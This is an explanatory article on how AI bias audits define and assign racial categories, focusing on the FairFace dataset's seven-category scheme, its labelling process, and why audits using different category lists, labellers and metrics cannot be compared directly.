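# Race categories in AI bias audits: the seven-category scheme and the problem of comparing studies

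## What a bias audit measures and how race enters it

A bias audit tests whether an AI system treats or depicts groups of people differently. Auditors run these tests on software that finds or analyses faces, on text-to-image models (which generate pictures from written descriptions) and on vision-language models (which answer questions about pictures). To compare racial groups, an auditor needs a list of categories and a way to assign each person to one. Many audits take their list from *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2021), a dataset of 108,501 face photographs labelled by race, gender and age. It uses seven racial categories: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. Other audits use four or five categories, and the same category name may cover different people in different audits.

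### Comparing groups

An auditor might test a program that guesses whether a face is a man's or a woman's, using 100 faces from group A and 100 from group B. If the program gets 4 wrong in group A and 12 wrong in group B, the error rates are 4% and 12%. The gap between them, 8 percentage points, is about the simplest bias score. The auditor could also divide one error rate by the other and report that errors are three times as common in group B. Dividing the accuracies instead, 96% by 88%, gives a ratio of 1.09, which makes the difference seem negligible even though all three figures come from the same test results.

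Real gaps can be wider. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) covers eight models that judge whether two photographs show the same person. One of them, FaceLLM-8B, had an error rate of 21.23% on the Asian group and 35.25% on the African group, a gap of 14 points. (Both are "equal error rates": the researchers set the model so that it accepted strangers and rejected genuine matches equally often.)

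The best-known audit of this kind, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), grouped people by gender and skin type instead of race. It tested commercial gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru avoided racial categories because people within one category vary widely in appearance, and because the categories differ between countries and change over time.

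### Two uses of race labels

Race labels can enter an audit before the system runs or after it.

In the first case, somebody labels a collection of photographs, and the auditor then tests the system on them. The system itself may have nothing to do with race. In August 2019, Kärkkäinen and Joo tested gender classifiers from Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on 7,476 FairFace photographs, with equal numbers from each race, gender and age group. The services only had to return a gender, and the race labels were used afterwards to group the results. IBM's service was right about 91.0% of White women and 75.8% of Black women. The services also failed to find some of the faces. Microsoft's mean accuracy across the groups was 80.6% if missed faces count as errors and 97.5% if they are excluded.

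Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026), in *WIDER-FAIR*, studied that earlier step, finding the face. One person labelled the faces in 16,256 images as Asian, Black, Indian or White, discarding any image that contained a doubtful case. The team then measured what share of each group's faces a detector located. Four groups produce six possible gaps, so the team summarised the disparity as one number, the standard deviation of the four rates. A detector trained without any Black faces found 91.1% of Asian faces, 83.5% of Black, 92.0% of Indian and 90.0% of White ones, a disparity of 0.033. The detector trained on all four groups had a disparity of 0.024. A standard deviation is much smaller than the widest gap, which was 8.5 points for the first detector. In the two-group example above, a gap of 8 points would become a disparity of 0.04.

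The same design works for vision-language models. *FairLens* (2026) pairs 1,505 photographs from UTKFace, another labelled face collection, with questions about hiring, law and healthcare. Some questions offer options such as "Nurse", "Doctor" and "Cannot tell", so an auditor can compare how often a model picks "Doctor" for each of five race groups.

In the second case there are no real people to label. A text-to-image model produces a batch of pictures, a classifier assigns a race to each, and the auditor compares the resulting shares with a reference distribution, meaning the group shares that the audit treats as correct. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, gave three image generators 150 prompts, each naming an occupation, a place or a surname, and collected 100 pictures per prompt. Google's model Gemini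 2.5 Flash sorted every picture into White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other. For the reference they used United States census data on the same occupation, place or surname, and they measured the distance between the two sets of shares with a standard formula, the total variation distance:

$$TVD(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{x} |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

Here P(x) is the share of pictures in category x and Q(x) is that category's share in the reference. The result is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. An invented batch of 100 pictures shows how it behaves:

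| Category | Pictures | Reference 1: population shares | Reference 2: equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 80% | 60% | 25% |
| Black | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Asian | 5% | 5% | 25% |
| Latino | 10% | 20% | 25% |

The differences from the population shares are 20, 10, 0 and 10 points. They add up to 40, and half of that gives a distance of 0.20, so 20 of the 100 pictures would have to change category to match the population. The distance from equal shares is 0.55. Mucher and colleagues' average distances from the census were 0.310 for Flux Schnell, 0.312 for Imagen 4 Fast and 0.452 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo.

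Researchers use both kinds of reference. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such audits, calls the equal-shares target demographic parity and the real-world target proportional representation. It also distinguishes bias, a measured difference, from fairness, which needs a norm to measure against. Choosing a reference therefore means choosing a norm, and the census is not automatically the right one. Mucher and colleagues give the example of American lawyers, about 5% of whom are Black, and point out that a generator that reproduced this figure could still reinforce a history of exclusion.

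*EquiSteer* (2026), a method for correcting image generators, targets equal shares of 20% for each of five classes. Before correction, human labellers classified the output of one generator, SDXL, as 68% White, 3% Black, 3% Asian, 8% Indian and 18% Latino. The reported deviation of 0.192 is a mean across the five classes, which makes it look small beside the averages from the census comparison. The total variation distance for the same shares is 0.48.

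Whatever formula an audit uses, its results depend on how the pictures are labeled. Every race figure in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) depends on the FairFace classifier, which was trained on the FairFace dataset and which other researchers also use to label faces automatically. The study kept four race categories. It dropped Middle Eastern and Latino, which earlier work had found the classifier tends to confuse with other groups. When the classifier assigned a face to an unused category, the study counted the result as an abstention, which happened for 2.5% of the 1,832 faces in its accuracy check.

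### Race, ethnicity and who does the labelling

Whether an audit calls its categories "races" or "ethnicities" doesn't reliably show which categories it includes. Kärkkäinen and Joo define race by physical traits and ethnicity by cultural similarities, so an Asian immigrant in Latin America can be Latino by ethnicity. They add that people often use the two words interchangeably, as the audit literature does. Their own list counts Latino as a race because they think an observer can judge it from a face. Mucher and colleagues note that Hispanic is an ethnic classification, not a racial one, and that Hispanic people can have any appearance, but they include it beside White, Black and Asian because of the size of the Latino population in the United States. Moussi and colleagues call Asian, Black, Indian and White "ethnicities", partly because European Union law protects people on grounds of racial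 or ethnic origin.

The distinction between perceived and self-identified race matters more in practice. Perceived race is the category an observer or a classifier assigns to a person from appearance, and self-identified race is the category a person chooses for themselves, as on a census form. The two can differ for the same person. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) draw on sociological work to match each measure to the outcomes it suits. Race as others see it suits studies of discrimination, and race judged from appearance alone suits studies of racial profiling and discrimination in public places. The category a person selects on a form suits studies of population change and disease rates. They warn that a study using the wrong measure may misstate or underreport a disparity.

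Strangers may take a woman for White even though she ticks "Latino" on forms. If a security guard, or a camera system trained on guards' decisions, singles out people who look Latino, she is probably not among those harmed, so an audit by perceived race puts her in the right group for measuring that harm. But if a hospital's software underestimates the needs of patients from Latino communities because past records show them receiving less care, she may well be among those harmed. Labels based on appearance would count her as White, making the measured gap smaller than the real one.

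Auditors cannot always choose how they get group labels. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, describe three methods. Asking people probably gives the most accurate labels, but many decline to answer, and companies worry about how the question will look. Paid annotators can label every record, but less accurately, and the expense rules this out for most large datasets. Statistical inference is the cheapest method at scale, so it is extremely common, though they consider it the most likely to be wrong when used alone. They think annotators' labels are useful for small, carefully made test sets in cases where the discrimination itself probably depends on how people look to others.

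An audit of pictures from a text-to-image model can only use perceived race, because the people in the pictures do not exist and so have no self-identified race to record. The labels in FairFace also record perceived race, since annotators judged the photographs and nobody asked the people in them. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (Atabuzzaman and Thomas, 2026) tested how well six models recognised gender and racial group in FairFace photographs and found near-zero accuracy on underrepresented racial groups. Accuracy in that result means agreement with the annotators.

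### Recall and the confusion matrix

To check a labeller, human or machine, an auditor compares its labels with a set of reference labels. The usual display is a confusion matrix, a table showing, for each true category, how often the labeller chose each possible label. ("True" here means only "according to the reference labels".) With 100 White and 100 Latino faces, it might look like this:

| Reference label | Labelled White | Labelled Latino | Total |
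|---|---|---|---|
| White | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Latino | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

Recall is the share of faces that belong to a category, by the reference labels, that the labeller puts in it. Each recall comes from a single row: 80% for White and 90% for Latino. Overall accuracy, 170 out of 200 or 85%, hides the difference between the two. (Moussi and colleagues also use the word recall for their detection rates, with "face" as the category.)

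The column totals matter for the second use of race labels. The reference labels put 100 faces in each group, but the labeller counts 90 White faces and 110 Latino ones. If a text-to-image model had produced these 200 pictures, an audit that expected equal shares would report that the model favours Latino faces, when all of that bias came from the labeller.

Errors in this direction occur. Mucher and colleagues had two team members label 300 of their generated pictures and compared the answers with Gemini's using kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Kappa was 0.786 between the two people and averaged 0.715 between them and Gemini. For the Hispanic category, agreement among all three fell to 0.463. Of the disagreements about that category, 59% were between Hispanic and White, and Gemini tended to label pictures Hispanic where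 the people chose White. The people also often disagreed with each other about the category, so it is unclear whose labels should have been the reference.

### When two audits are comparable

Suppose that two audits of one image generator both report a share of "Asian" faces. The first uses the list in *WIDER-FAIR*, where Indian is a separate category, and a single human annotator labels the faces. The second uses Mucher and colleagues' list, which has no Indian category, so Gemini has to label a face that an observer would call Indian as Asian or something else. The two shares could differ by several points even if both teams looked at the same pictures, and readers could not tell why from the published percentages. Using the same category names only partly solves the problem, because *One Label, One Billion Faces* (Khan and Fu, 2021) describes the racial categories used in computer vision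 as ill-defined and unstable across time and place. Two audits can be compared only if their groups contain the same kinds of people, the auditors labelled those people in the same way, and they scored the results on the same list.

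## How FairFace chose and labelled its seven categories

When Kärkkäinen and Joo began work on FairFace, the large public face collections mostly showed White people. Researchers had built them from photographs of celebrities and politicians or from web searches, and one study had found that around 80% of the faces in most large collections had lighter skin. Kärkkäinen and Joo wanted a collection with roughly equal numbers from each racial group, so they first had to define the groups.

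### From a census list to seven categories

FairFace started with six categories that it attributes to the US Census Bureau: White, Black, Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander, Native American, and Latino. It kept Latino as a race on the grounds that it is visible in the face. It then split off Middle Eastern, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian people because these groups "look clearly distinct". FairFace does not say which original category each new one came from, but its comparison of earlier datasets puts Middle Eastern under White, puts East and Southeast Asian under Asian, and gives Indian its own column. Data collection turned up very few Native Americans or Pacific Islanders, so FairFace dropped both categories, which left seven.

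Kärkkäinen and Joo added categories based on appearance and removed those with too few available photos. The evidence that the seven groups look distinct is thin. When they used face-recognition software to plot a sample of their faces, placing similar faces close together, the groups were only "loosely separated". They partly blamed the software, which had probably learned mostly from White faces. The number of available photos is a poor guide to which groups an audit needs, because a system can treat Native Americans badly even if few of them post pictures on Flickr. Other audits tend to leave out the same groups. Mucher and colleagues, who also began with census categories, moved Native Americans and Pacific Islanders into "Other" because general-purpose classifiers are most reliable for Black, Asian and White faces.

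In their 2019 preprint, Kärkkäinen and Joo wrote that "race is not a discrete concept". The published paper of 2021 omits that sentence and adds a caveat about the labellers' subjectivity. Kärkkäinen and Joo reject skin colour as a replacement for race in both versions.

### Finding the faces

Most of the photographs came from YFCC100M, a large public collection of Flickr pictures, and a few came from Twitter, online newspapers and other websites. Kärkkäinen and Joo ran face-detection software over the Flickr pictures, without choosing particular people, and kept faces that were at least 50 by 50 pixels. They used only pictures whose licences allow commercial use and modification.

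Nobody had recorded the race of the people in these pictures, so the authors could not balance the groups from the start. They drew a first batch of 7,125 faces at random, regardless of where the pictures came from, and had workers label them. They used the labels to estimate the racial mix in each country's pictures, then adjusted how many pictures they took from each country so that White faces would not dominate. Once they had enough White faces from the United States and Europe, they stopped sampling there.

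An invented example shows why this saves work. In one country's pictures, 5% of the faces are Latino and 80% are White; in another's, 60% are Latino and 15% are White. To find 3,000 Latino faces, workers would have to label 60,000 faces from the first country, including 48,000 White ones, but only 5,000 from the second, including 750 White ones.

The drawback is that race in FairFace is partly tied to the country a photograph comes from. White faces probably come largely from the United States and Europe, and the other groups largely from elsewhere. Cameras, lighting and clothing may also differ between countries. If a system does worse on FairFace's Latino faces than on its White ones, differences between the photographs may be part of the reason, and the result may not apply to Latino people in the United States. The crop also matters, because a wider one shows more of the surroundings.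 Kärkkäinen and Joo offer both a tight and a wide crop, and they used the wide one for their own test of commercial services.

### Labelling the faces

Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, judged the race, gender and age group of each face. If at least two agreed, their answer became the label. If all three disagreed, Kärkkäinen and Joo sent the picture to three new workers, and discarded it if they did not agree either. Kärkkäinen and Joo considered the remaining labels "still noisy", so they trained a model on them, ran it over the same photographs, and rechecked by hand every picture where the model and the label differed.

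The agreement rule removes fewer doubtful faces than one might expect. Take a face that half of all workers would call Latino, 30% would call White and 20% would call Middle Eastern. If the workers judge independently, and two matching answers are enough in either round, the possible outcomes before the model check are:

| Outcome | After the first round | After both rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled Latino | 50.0% | 59.0% |
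| Labelled White | 21.6% | 25.5% |
| Labelled Middle Eastern | 10.4% | 12.3% |
| No agreement | 18.0% | 3.2% |

The 21.6% for White, for example, is the chance that exactly two of the three workers choose White (3 × 0.3² × 0.7) plus the chance that all three do (0.3³). The rule discards this face about one time in thirty. Otherwise the face enters the dataset under a single label, even though half of all workers would choose a different label from the most likely one. If every worker picked one of the seven categories at random, the rule would still keep about 63% of pictures.

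The model check is good at catching slips, such as a wrong click on an easy face, but much worse at catching mistakes that most workers share, because the model learned from those workers' labels. If they usually labelled light-skinned Latino people White, the model would learn to do the same, and nobody would recheck those pictures. The check probably also makes the labels easier for a similar model to reproduce, so the FairFace classifier's accuracy on FairFace photographs may overstate how good it is. Kärkkäinen and Joo do not say how many pictures they discarded or relabelled.

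### What the labels leave out

The labels record only perceived race, so *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), which uses FairFace to study how models treat different groups, calls people "black-annotated" instead of Black. Each face also has exactly one race label. Someone with a Black parent and an Indian parent gets whichever label two workers agreed on, possibly one that fits neither parent, such as Latino. An auditor therefore cannot identify people of mixed ancestry from the labels or measure how a system treats them.

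None of the seven labels means "unclear". *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022), a study of an older type of image generator, found the seven categories too ambiguous for its purpose. The researchers kept Black and White and merged the other five into a third group. They then had workers relabel every picture in the analysis, with "Cannot Determine" as an added option.

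*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, criticises face datasets for hardly ever explaining how their makers chose the racial categories, an omission that makes the categories seem more objective than they are. FairFace does better than most because its paper explains where its list came from, though only in one paragraph. The survey accepts that having outsiders label people's race may be the only way to test for some biases.

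### The case for the scheme

Kärkkäinen and Joo defend their list by noting that earlier datasets left out or merged major groups. UTKFace, for example, merges Middle Eastern with White and East Asian with Southeast Asian, and it has no Latino category. The two researchers describe FairFace as the first large collection of everyday photographs to include Latino and Middle Eastern people and to separate East from Southeast Asians. They call leaving out such major groups "a strong form of discrimination". It can also distort research, because social scientists estimate who uses a social network by classifying users' pictures. A classifier that handles some groups badly will miscount them, which may affect policy.

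The argument is good, but it also applies to FairFace. FairFace left out Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because it found too few pictures of them, and the makers of older datasets could have given the same reason for leaving out other groups.

To support their case for FairFace, Kärkkäinen and Joo trained the same kind of neural network to recognise gender, using FairFace, UTKFace, CelebA (celebrities) and LFWA+ (newspaper photographs) separately. They tested all four models on faces from other sources: 5,000 from tweets posted in France, Iraq, the Philippines and Venezuela; 8,000 from news outlets; and 8,000 from a collection about protests. Mechanical Turk workers labelled these faces too.

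| Training data | Images | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy in any group | Group with the lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 108,000 | 94.4% | 87.3% | East Asian men |
| UTKFace | 20,000 | 85.9% | 73.0% | Middle Eastern women |
| CelebA | 200,000 | 86.6% | 65.3% | East Asian men |
| LFWA+ | 13,000 | 76.6% | 43.2% | Black women |

The groups here are the fourteen combinations of race and gender. To express the spread as one number, the authors divide the accuracy in the best group by the accuracy in the worst and take the logarithm:

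$$\varepsilon = \log_{10}\frac{\text{highest group accuracy}}{\text{lowest group accuracy}}$$

A model that did equally well on every group would score 0. FairFace's best group is at 99.1%, so its score is the logarithm of 99.1/87.3, or 0.055. UTKFace scores 0.127 and LFWA+ 0.359.

FairFace is five times as large as UTKFace, but size does not explain the whole difference in accuracy. Kärkkäinen and Joo's preprint reports that a model trained on only 9,000 FairFace images had an overall accuracy of 92.6%, averaged over the three test collections. The models trained on UTKFace and CelebA averaged 90.4% and 87.0%.

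These results support the choice of photographs more than the choice of categories. A model can learn to recognise gender without race labels. The labels helped because they led the authors to countries that older collections had neglected, and a different list of races might have led to much the same photographs. The list did matter for reporting the results. The UTKFace model correctly identified the gender of 86.4% of White women and 73.0% of Middle Eastern women, and a test that counted both groups as White would have hidden the difference.

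### From CLIP to current audits

OpenAI made early, prominent use of the scheme in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture. The researchers used CLIP to assign each of 10,000 FairFace photographs the best-fitting label from a list of 21. Fourteen labels combined a race with a gender, four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan"), and three concerned crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). CLIP gave a non-human label to 14.4% of Black faces and to at most 7.6% of any other group. It gave a crime label to 24.9% of White, 24.4% of Indian, 16.4% of Black and 1.3% of East Asian faces.

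The researchers then added the label "child". The share of children aged 3 to 9 who were given a crime-related or non-human label fell from 35.0% to 4.3%, with the same model and photographs.

In a footnote, OpenAI's team called the categories "reductive" and objected that FairFace lacks entire large demographic groups, "effectively erasing such categories". They used the scheme anyway so that they could compare their results with earlier work. That is a sensible reason, but it also helps keep a flawed list in use, because each study that adopts the list gives later studies more results to compare with.

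In one of those comparisons, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* lists the FairFace classifier's accuracy at recognising race as 75.4% for non-White faces, against 92.8% for a version of CLIP fitted to the FairFace labels. Kärkkäinen and Joo obtained the 75.4% figure with four categories (White, Black, Asian and Indian), although a footnote in the CLIP paper describes the classifier as choosing only between White and non-White. A classifier has more ways to be wrong with four options than with two, so the 17-point gap means little unless both models had the same options.

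Researchers can download the photographs from Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and models. According to the *Dataset Card for FairFace*, the public version has 86,744 training images and 10,954 validation images, 97,698 in all. That is about a tenth fewer than the 108,501 that many papers cite, presumably because the authors held back a test set. Each image has one race label and no record of how the workers voted, so auditors cannot set aside faces the workers disagreed on. The card has headings for the annotation process, the annotators and the dataset's biases, but the only text under each is the placeholder "More Information Needed". Readers have to follow the card's link to the paper to learn where the categories came from.

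At least nine papers from 2025 and 2026 still rely on FairFace's photographs, labels or classifier. Siddiqui, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) chose FairFace for *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* because its groups are balanced and it separates Middle Eastern, East Asian and Southeast Asian people. They tested four CLIP-type models on 33 healthcare jobs. For each job, each model ranked FairFace photographs by how well they fitted a phrase such as "Photo of a surgeon", and the team counted the races among the top 100. Averaged across the four models, the top 100 for "surgeon" contained 32.5 Indian faces, 17.5 Latino, 13.5 Southeast Asian, 12.75 White, 11.5 East Asian, 6.75 Black and 5.5 Middle Eastern.

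Siddiqui and colleagues treat equal shares, one seventh for each race, as the absence of bias. They measure the distance from equal shares with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$JS(p,b) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i b_i \log\frac{b_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i+b_i}{2}$$

Here p holds the observed shares, b the equal shares and m the midpoint between the two. The result is 0 for equal shares and cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69. The average shares for "surgeon" give 0.037, while their total variation distance from equal shares is 0.21, so readers can't compare scores from the two formulas directly. The target also depends on the list of categories. With seven equal shares, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian faces should together make up 43% of surgeons, and White faces 14%. The many Indian faces may arise partly because the models respond to something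 in the pictures other than race, given how FairFace sampled by country.

Other audits of vision-language models use the photographs in different ways. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) pairs 3,570 of them, covering all seven racial groups, with yes-or-no questions about 100 personality traits. If the probability of a "Yes" differs between groups, it counts the difference as bias. *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025) has models guess people's occupations from a list that includes "Criminal". It uses 30 faces for each combination of race and gender, so one changed answer moves a group's result by 3.3 percentage points. *From Global to Local* (2025) uses FairFace to measure bias in CLIP models before developers adapt them to particular tasks.

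Companies also use FairFace. On the model card for its vision-language model *paligemma2 10b mix 448*, Google reports how often captions of FairFace photographs were toxic. For the version with 10 billion parameters, the rate was 0.39% in the ethnic group with the highest rate and 0.07% in the median group. The card does not name the groups.

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) has models predict ethnicity and compares the results for men and women. Its FairFace results therefore concern gender bias, even though every prediction is a race label.

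Audits of text-to-image models mostly need the FairFace classifier, and they often reduce its seven categories to four. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) does this in its test of eight image generators. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce bias in such generators, merges East and Southeast Asian, then drops Latino and Middle Eastern after checking the classifier's confusion matrix. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* leaves out the same two groups. Kärkkäinen and Joo distribute the classifier in a seven-race version and a four-race version (White, Black, Asian and Indian), so two audits that name the FairFace classifier may have used different lists. The four-race version has no label for Latino or Middle Eastern people, whose absence from earlier datasets was a main reason for building FairFace.

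## Whether a label means the same in different datasets

Kärkkäinen and Joo list seven race categories without saying who belongs in each, so "Indian" or "Latino" in FairFace means whatever the workers on Mechanical Turk took it to mean. Other face datasets use some of the same category names but got their labels from nationality records, search terms or software. The meanings differ much more for some groups than for others.

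### Hard cases for the seven names

The seven categories mix different kinds of label. "White" and "Black" are colour words, "Indian" refers to a country, "East Asian", "Southeast Asian" and "Middle Eastern" refer to regions, and "Latino" is an identity tied to Latin America and its languages. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same list to label people in a collection of about 400 million captioned web images. They call the mixture "inherently inconsistent" but kept it to stay in line with earlier work.

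A list like this can give one person two correct labels, or none. Girrbach and colleagues searched captions for country names, so they had to decide which countries went with which label. They started from the United Nations' subregions and made some changes by hand, such as moving Iran from South Asian to Middle Eastern and Sudan from Middle Eastern to Black. They admit that these choices are subjective. Their "South Asian" corresponds to FairFace's "Indian".

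| Person | Label from the country list | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistani | South Asian | FairFace calls the category "Indian" |
| Turk | Middle Eastern | Some older datasets merge Middle Eastern with White |
| Kazakh | None | The list leaves out Central Asia |
| Ethiopian | Black | Classifiers often disagree about Ethiopian faces |
| Afro-Brazilian | Latino | "Black" is also correct |
| Person from Northeast India | South Asian | May look East Asian to an observer |
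| Indigenous Peruvian | Latino | FairFace dropped "Native American" |

Taken literally, "Indian" excludes Pakistanis, so the category ends at a border created by the partition of a colonial empire. Khan and Fu think it is more reasonable to read the label as covering the whole subcontinent. That reading includes Pakistan, but it also gives the category longer outer borders, and people on either side of a border tend to look alike. It also doesn't help with people from Northeast India. They are Indian by geography, but some have features that are more common in East Asia, and most people would not expect them to be in a separate category from East Asians. An annotator who sees only the face will probably label it by appearance.

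The country list does not assign the Kazakh to any category. Girrbach and colleagues also made a list of ethnic terms, which puts "Turkic" under Middle Eastern and "Mongolian" under East Asian. Kazakh is a Turkic language, which suggests Middle Eastern, but an annotator might well choose East Asian from a photograph. The word "Asian" by itself appears under both East Asian and South Asian.

An Afro-Brazilian person fits two labels, because the country list assigns Brazil to Latino while the ethnic term "Afro-Latino" counts as Black. FairFace allows only one label per face. The list also assigns the whole Caribbean, including Jamaica and Haiti, to Latino. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that a single Latino label hides how a system treats Afro-Latinos, some of whom face discrimination as Black people, including from other Latinos. Indigenous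 Peruvians also fall under this label and can't be distinguished within it.

The meaning of some labels also varies by country. According to Mickel, Australians call Aboriginal people Black, which Americans would not, and South Africans class people of mixed African ancestry as "coloured" where Americans would call them Black. So if an audit uses labels from another country's annotators, those labels may reflect a different idea of who belongs in the group. Even American studies differ from one another, with some counting Filipinos as Asian and others as Hispanic.

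### What dataset makers explain

Written definitions would settle some of these cases, but they are rare. In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) read the documentation of 92 image databases used or mentioned in 277 papers on facial analysis. Fifteen of the databases had a race label on every image. For nine of these, the makers explained neither where the categories came from nor how they were applied. For three they explained only how the categories were applied, and for the other three they explained both.

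Even that last figure is too high, because two of the three databases, judging by the examples in the paper, recorded skin colour or facial measurements instead of the usual racial categories. The third, 10k US Adult Faces, took its list of categories from demographic surveys of Mechanical Turk workers. Meanwhile, Scheuerman and colleagues found that database makers described lighting, image quality and camera angles at length.

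Race labels vary widely between datasets. The Radboud Faces Database has two racial categories, "Caucasian" and "Moroccan". MORPH draws on public records, which listed 33 people under more than one race. Its makers settled these cases one at a time, either by keeping the race given on at least half of a person's images or by judging by eye if the team broadly agreed. They labelled people who were hard to place, such as those of mixed race, as "Other".

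Mickel proposes a questionnaire in which dataset makers would explain, among other things, how ethnic groups fit into their racial categories, which most documentation leaves out. She tried it on the records behind COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants in Florida will reoffend. The records use six racial categories, and she answered many of the questions with some form of "unclear", including who had decided each defendant's race.

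### Four datasets with the same four labels

Since the definitions are missing, the only way to learn what a label means is to look at how the dataset uses it. Khan and Fu did this for FairFace, RFW, BFW and LAOFIW. All four have categories that correspond to Black, White, Asian and South Asian, but their makers filled these categories in very different ways.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2018) built the dataset in *Racial Faces in-the-Wild* (RFW) from images of celebrities. They selected Asian and Indian people by recorded nationality. For Caucasian and African people, they used race estimates from Face++ software and checked some of the doubtful images by hand. Two of the four labels thus start from nationality and the other two from appearance. Under this rule, an Indian actor from the Northeast would count as Indian whatever she looked like, but a British actor with parents from Delhi would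 not.

Later users can lose track of how a dataset was labeled. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025), which proposes continuous ethnicity labels instead of fixed groups, describes the labels in RFW and a related dataset as based on skin tone, but Wang and colleagues do not describe their method that way.

BFW has 25 photographs of each of 800 people. *Balancing Biases and Preserving Privacy on Balanced Faces in the Wild* (2021) reports that BFW's makers ran classifiers on a list of names and then on the matching faces, and that four face-recognition experts checked the results. The makers of LAOFIW, described in *Turning a Blind Eye* (2018), searched Bing for images using 43 words for people's origins, such as "German" or "Polish". They removed duplicates and sorted the remaining 14,000 pictures by hand into four groups, chosen because they look distinct from each other: sub-Saharan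 Africa, the Indian subcontinent, Europe and East Asia. Kärkkäinen and Joo avoided searches of this kind because the results may be mostly stereotypical faces.

Khan and Fu trained classifiers to label photographs across datasets, rather than asking the original labellers to do it. They trained one classifier on 80% of each dataset and kept the other 20% for testing, using the same type of neural network each time. They merged FairFace's East and Southeast Asian faces and left out its Latino and Middle Eastern ones, so that every classifier used the same four labels. The label the BFW classifier gives a new face is roughly a prediction of the label BFW's makers would have given it.

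The table gives each classifier's accuracy.

| Classifier trained on | Tested on BFW | Tested on FairFace | Tested on LAOFIW | Tested on RFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | 90.3% | 64.1% | 71.4% | 81.1% |
| FairFace | 77.9% | 85.7% | 78.2% | 87.0% |
| LAOFIW | 83.0% | 64.4% | 80.9% | 82.0% |
| RFW | 89.5% | 74.8% | 78.1% | 93.0% |

The classifiers do much better than random guessing, which would be right about 25% of the time, so the four datasets have a lot in common. But they are far from interchangeable, since replacing FairFace's own labels with those of the BFW classifier would change the label on more than a third of the faces.

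Different ideas about race are only one possible reason. The FairFace classifier did slightly better on RFW than on FairFace's own test faces, which suggests that FairFace's photographs are harder to classify. The BFW classifier's 90.3% on its own dataset may also be too high, because Khan and Fu seem to have split the photographs, rather than the people, between the training and test sets. If so, the classifier had already seen nearly everyone in the test set.

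### Measuring agreement with Fleiss' kappa

Accuracy treats one dataset's labels as correct. To avoid choosing a winner, Khan and Fu also measured how well the four classifiers agreed with each other. They used Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa that works with more than two labellers:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P}-\bar{P}_e}{1-\bar{P}_e}$$

Here $\bar{P}$ is the share of pairs of labellers who agree on a face, averaged over all faces, and $\bar{P}_e$ is the share expected by chance. Four classifiers make six pairs. All six pairs agree if the classifiers all choose the same label, three agree if they split three to one, and two agree if they split two to two.

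Suppose the classifiers agree completely on 70 faces out of 100, split three to one on 20 and split two to two on 10. The average agreement is 0.70 × 1 + 0.20 × 1/2 + 0.10 × 1/3, or 0.833. If all four labels are equally common, chance agreement is 0.25, and kappa is (0.833 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.78.

The standard formula for kappa estimates chance agreement from the labels the classifiers gave, which can mislead when all the faces come from one group. With 34 Korean faces, nearly all the labels would be "Asian", so chance agreement would be close to 1 and kappa could be close to 0 even if the classifiers hardly ever disagreed. Khan and Fu report a kappa of 0.96 for such a group, so they presumably used a different chance level, perhaps one in four. In that case, 0.96 fits complete agreement on 32 of the faces and a three-to-one split on the other two. Khan and Fu warn that kappa is hard to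 interpret in absolute terms, and they mostly compare one score with another.

### Which labels are the most consistent

The scores differ a lot between labels. Each column below shows how well the four classifiers agreed on the faces in one dataset, grouped by the label the dataset gives them.

| Label | BFW | FairFace | LAOFIW | RFW | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
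| Asian | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| South Asian | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.645 |
| White | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.615 |

White has the lowest average score, but only because of BFW and FairFace. In LAOFIW and RFW, South Asian scores lowest. FairFace has the lowest score in every row, and its score for White faces, 0.44, is the lowest in the table. If chance agreement is one in four, two of the classifiers picked at random would agree on about 58% of those faces.

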